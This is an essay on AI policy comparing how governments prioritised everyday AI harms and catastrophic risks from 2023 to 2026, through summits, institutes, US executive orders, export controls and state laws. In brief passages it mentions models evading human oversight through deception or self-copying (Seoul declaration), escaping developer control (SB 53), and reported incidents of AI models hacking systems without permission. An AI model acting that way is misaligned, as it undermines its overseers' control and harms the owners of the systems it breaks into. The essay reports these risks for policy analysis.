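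Müller and Spielkamp worry that an official who ranked projects by the expected number of lives saved would put present harms last, even if every voter cared about them. Reducing the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive. If the calculation includes everyone who might live in later centuries, the figure becomes so large that no programme against wrongful arrests could compete. Müller and Spielkamp also object that the probabilities are only personal judgements, and that the calculation cannot account for rights such as dignity and autonomy.

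Price gives the best answer, in a reply to *Nature*. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His argument does not depend on counting future generations, and he accepts that the probabilities are rough, as they often are in risk management. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. He wants governments to take the risk seriously without spending everything on it, and he thinks limited money is a reason to handle short-term and long-term risks together.

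Present harms and extinction risk are easier to address together when the same work serves both. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. If rules let outsiders inspect a company's models, for example, inspectors could find both racial bias and an ability to help make weapons. As with other dual-use measures, the overlap is limited, because a test for bias in hiring software reveals little about whether a model would resist human control.

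Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large the risk of extinction is. Hanna and Bender called it imagined, and if they are right, any time officials spend on it is wasted. But they were judging the systems of 2023, and AI has become far more capable since. If the risk is substantial, officials may be justified in setting aside some other work to address it.

The critics' reply remains strongest for an office with a fixed staff. If a regulator has 20 AI specialists and assigns 15 of them to catastrophic risks, five are left to investigate complaints about hiring software, however worried the public is about it. That change would not show up in opinion polls but might show up in timekeeping records, as the FBI's shift of agents from ordinary crime to terrorism did.

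## Which AI risks have governments put first, and why?

National governments have mostly put AI's threats to security first, especially cyberattacks, while American states have passed laws on both catastrophic risk and harm to children. Work on biased decisions has dropped the most in priority. Neither the dilution claim nor the crowding-out claim explains this pattern well, because everyday and catastrophic risks often rose or fell in priority together. When both fell, governments usually prioritized economic growth instead.

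Most of the evidence comes from government declarations, mandates, orders and laws. These show which risks officials meant to work on, but not how many people worked on them or how much governments spent.

### Four summits

Britain held the first of four international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) called everyday concerns such as bias and privacy "critically important" and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. But the signatories planned joint work only on the risks of frontier AI. For everyday harms, they welcomed the efforts other international bodies were already making.

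| Summit | Host | Stated aims | Final text | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Mentions everyday harms but plans work on frontier risk | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Covers all three, with detail on weapons and loss of control | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) |
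| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Access to reliable AI, environmental sustainability, global governance | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the US or UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access, skills, growth and social good | Lists voluntary schemes for spreading AI's benefits | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

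The British government chose frontier risk as the subject of the Bletchley summit, a year after ChatGPT's release, when the technology seemed new to most politicians. No AI disaster had put it on the agenda. The summit gave frontier risk a programme and everyday harms only a paragraph, which a critic of extinction talk could cite as a case of crowding out. But there had been no earlier summit from which everyday harms could have been displaced.

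The agenda widened at Seoul. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* had announced talks on safety first, followed by inclusion and innovation. Catastrophic risk was treated in more detail as these subjects joined it, whereas it should have been treated more vaguely if the dilution claim were right. In the statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers named specific dangers, including models that help someone make biological weapons and models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. They also planned to develop proposals by the next summit on the point at which such risks become severe.

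The hosts of the next summit, in Paris, had other priorities. The IEEE Computer Society lists three objectives for the summit. Only the one on access mentions safety, and only as a quality that AI should have. Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain objected partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security.

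The New Delhi summit declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), no longer contains the word "safety". It doesn't contain "risk" either, although one section deals with "secure and trusted AI". The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration.

Safety was the whole agenda in 2023, one of three aims in 2024, and absent in 2026. This sequence only partly fits the dilution claim, which says that everyday harms take the space, because those harms dropped off the agenda too. The New Delhi text does not mention bias, privacy or discrimination. Jobs appear only as a matter of skills and retraining, and energy only as a matter of efficiency. Access to AI and the growth it might bring replaced both kinds of risk.

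The choice of host probably explains most of this. India's summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, "India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration," *Fortune*, 2026). A government whose companies do not build the most advanced models may worry more about lacking access to them than about the harm they could do. The number of signatories also matters. The 27 countries whose ministers signed at Seoul could agree on a paragraph about deceptive models more easily than 87 could, because negotiators tend to cut whatever any signatory objects to.

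The declarations may also exaggerate how far governments lost interest. At Seoul, ministers welcomed the interim edition of an international scientific report on AI safety. The report continued to cover both everyday and catastrophic risks while the summit declarations dropped both, and its 2026 edition included deliberate misuse, loss of control and mass job losses.

### The renamed institutes

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, mainly to study dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent AI. Meyer (2025) reported that the institute also focused partly on misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*,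 states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

This is the clearest case of an everyday AI harm losing its place in an official programme. But the new priorities still included other everyday harms that already have victims, as well as catastrophic risk. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and fraud was also on the list. Kyle's change therefore kept the everyday harms that concern the police and dropped those that concern fairness.

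It is unclear how much work on bias stopped. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, there was little work on bias to lose. Outside government, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected instead to the UK institute's new partnership with a Defence Ministry laboratory, warning that military use of frontier models could itself threaten national security because the models have security weaknesses. None of them had figures for staff or spending, so the announcement proves that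 the institute lost its mandate to work on bias, but not that staff were moved to other work.

Loss of control stayed on the British agenda under the new name. Ten days later, the government warned Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and gave the institute a critical role in dealing with these risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

No incident prompted the name change. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said only that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The announcement presented the institute as part of the government's plan for growth, on the grounds that public confidence would lead more people to use AI.

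The American institute was also renamed without an incident to prompt it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement does not mention loss of control. Focusing on demonstrable risks favours some catastrophic threats over others, because a tester can show today that a model finds software flaws, but may find it much harder to show that a future model would resist human control.

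MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from an American advocacy group, welcomed the centre as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That fairly describes its testing for weapons and cyberattacks, but the wider federal programme had already shrunk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to test their systems and report to the government, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order also covered privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

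This episode counts against both claims. One executive order had covered both everyday and catastrophic risks, and neither had displaced the other. A new president then revoked the whole order because he thought it hindered innovation.

### From a new model to limits on releases

In an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed basic facts about the government's new rules for advanced AI that nobody outside the government could establish. They included which models the rules covered, who had seen them, and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The administration had promised to leave the industry alone but was now deciding when companies could release their products.

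The change began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at cybersecurity tasks, including hacking. The White House drafted an order and invited AI executives to the signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). President Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The main difference, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, was that the government would see a new model up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

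The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government early access and help it choose which other organisations get them first, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can fix their weaknesses.

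All of this was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban on foreigners using Fable "chaotic". Anthropic had to withdraw both models for all users until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government allowed a broad release in July.

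In August, officials finished the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, after a White House meeting with technology companies, that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had still not published it.

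The order clearly puts cyberattacks first. As written, a model that could help someone create a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, though the unpublished framework may be broader. The order contains nothing on bias, job losses or children, but these had already lost their place in federal policy more than a year earlier.

Defending against cyberattacks may still take money from other work. The order provided no new money, but gave the White House budget office 30 days to find existing grant programmes that could fund applicants developing AI tools to detect software flaws. The smallpox campaign of 2002 also began with an instruction to pay for it out of grants that states already had. The order does not name the grants, so it is unclear which other work might lose funding. Repairing software flaws should still have some wider benefit, because it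 keeps out ordinary thieves as well as hostile governments.

Concern about cyberattacks less clearly explains the treatment of Anthropic. The company had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since early in the year over military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary published at the time, expressed suspicion that officials were punishing a company they disliked. Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), accepted that the controls might have been legitimate but thought the dispute left little reason to trust the administration. His employer is a think tank that usually opposes President Trump.

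A grudge against Anthropic cannot explain the whole policy, because the government also restricted OpenAI. Conner argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That may well be why OpenAI complied, but it does not explain why officials asked. The best explanation is that a new capability alarmed officials and that security agencies were ready to take charge of it. The dispute with Anthropic may have affected how harshly they treated that company.

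Germany shows the same preference for cybersecurity. LawAI, a legal research institute, finds that the decision behind the country's planned AI institute seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, although one official has since indicated that the new institute's work will be broader.

### State laws on catastrophe and on children

American states, which had fewer security agencies to satisfy, took a different course. In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the state's Office of Emergency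 Services. That office also handles earthquakes and wildfires, so the state's all-hazards agenda now includes AI catastrophes.

Two weeks later the governor signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

No disaster preceded the first law, but a persistent sponsor helped it. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill, its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with a milder one. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides had campaigned for the second law, and it helped that the public could easily picture those deaths. Neither law seems to have delayed the other.

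Other states followed California in legislating on catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. In 2028 it will become the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

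Both kinds of law could advance because passing them used few scarce resources. Companies bear most of the cost of writing frameworks or changing a chatbot, whereas a preparedness grant comes out of a public budget. Displacement could appear in enforcement, because California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and has a limited number of lawyers. SB 243 depends less on officials because it lets injured users sue.

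The federal government did not treat these laws alike. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order to discourage state AI regulation and asked for federal legislation to override it. Morrison Foerster (2025) noted that the final version limited this request in ways an earlier draft had not, including by exempting state laws that protect children. The order contained no such exemption for laws on catastrophic risk, and it singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

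This is better evidence for the dilution claim than anything at the summits, since a harm that voters see every day received protection that catastrophic risk did not. It also shows that "everyday harms" is too broad a category for predicting which risks governments will put first. Protecting children has support in both US parties, while bias has become a partisan subject in the United States and lost priority in Washington and London within weeks.

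### Jobs, electricity and chatbots in the 2026 elections

Public concern leaned towards everyday harms in the November 2026 elections. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients. The firm's earlier *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026) had also treated the cost of the power grid as an election issue. Gardner (2026) observed in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that some places also had AI questions on the ballot.

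These subjects can hold attention without a catastrophe because people encounter them regularly. A family gets an electricity bill every month, and a river town floods every few years. If elections alone set the agenda, the dilution claim would probably be right.

The results were less one-sided. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and those funded by the industry did poorly. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which, according to Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026), upset Republican plans to override state AI laws. This helps California's law on catastrophic risk as much as its law on chatbots.

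The new Congress will be a better test, because it has a limited number of hearing days. Democrats will control the committees and their subpoena power (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). A committee that spends the spring on electricity prices has less time for the June export controls. But members could also trade support. Conner doubts that rules for frontier models alone would restore public trust, so he wants Congress to combine them with bans on the most harmful uses of AI and a response to fears about jobs. Civil defence officials struck a similar bargain when they let towns use their programmes for floods. Any law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

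### How AI differs from terrorism in 2001

No AI catastrophe has shaped government priorities as the September 11 attacks did. The nearest equivalent is the announcement of Mythos, which meets part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was sudden and revealed that harm could come later. But it had no victims and no specific location. The company that built the model also learned of the danger first and chose when to tell the public, whereas the attacks surprised both officials and citizens.

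Conner mentions numerous smaller incidents, disclosed during 2026, in which AI models hacked systems without permission. These incidents have added to the pressure on governments but have not produced a common response.

The lack of an AI catastrophe shows most clearly in funding. The 2001 attacks brought billions of dollars in new grants, but the June 2026 order came with no comparable sum. When agencies get a new priority without new money, they have to take staff from other work, as the FBI did. AI could therefore displace more of that work per dollar than terrorism did, although the amounts are so far much smaller.

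The attacks also determined which danger the government would prepare for. AI's dangers are more varied, and no single disaster has shown which matters most, so officials have had more freedom to choose. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result in Washington as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case decisions without clear rules.

Governments' AI priorities have not lasted long. Biden's order on AI lasted 15 months, and in little more than two years the summit declarations went from warning of catastrophe to omitting the word "risk". Terrorism, by contrast, still has a reserved share of homeland security grants 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The state AI laws may last longer than Biden's order, since a new governor cannot revoke a statute alone.
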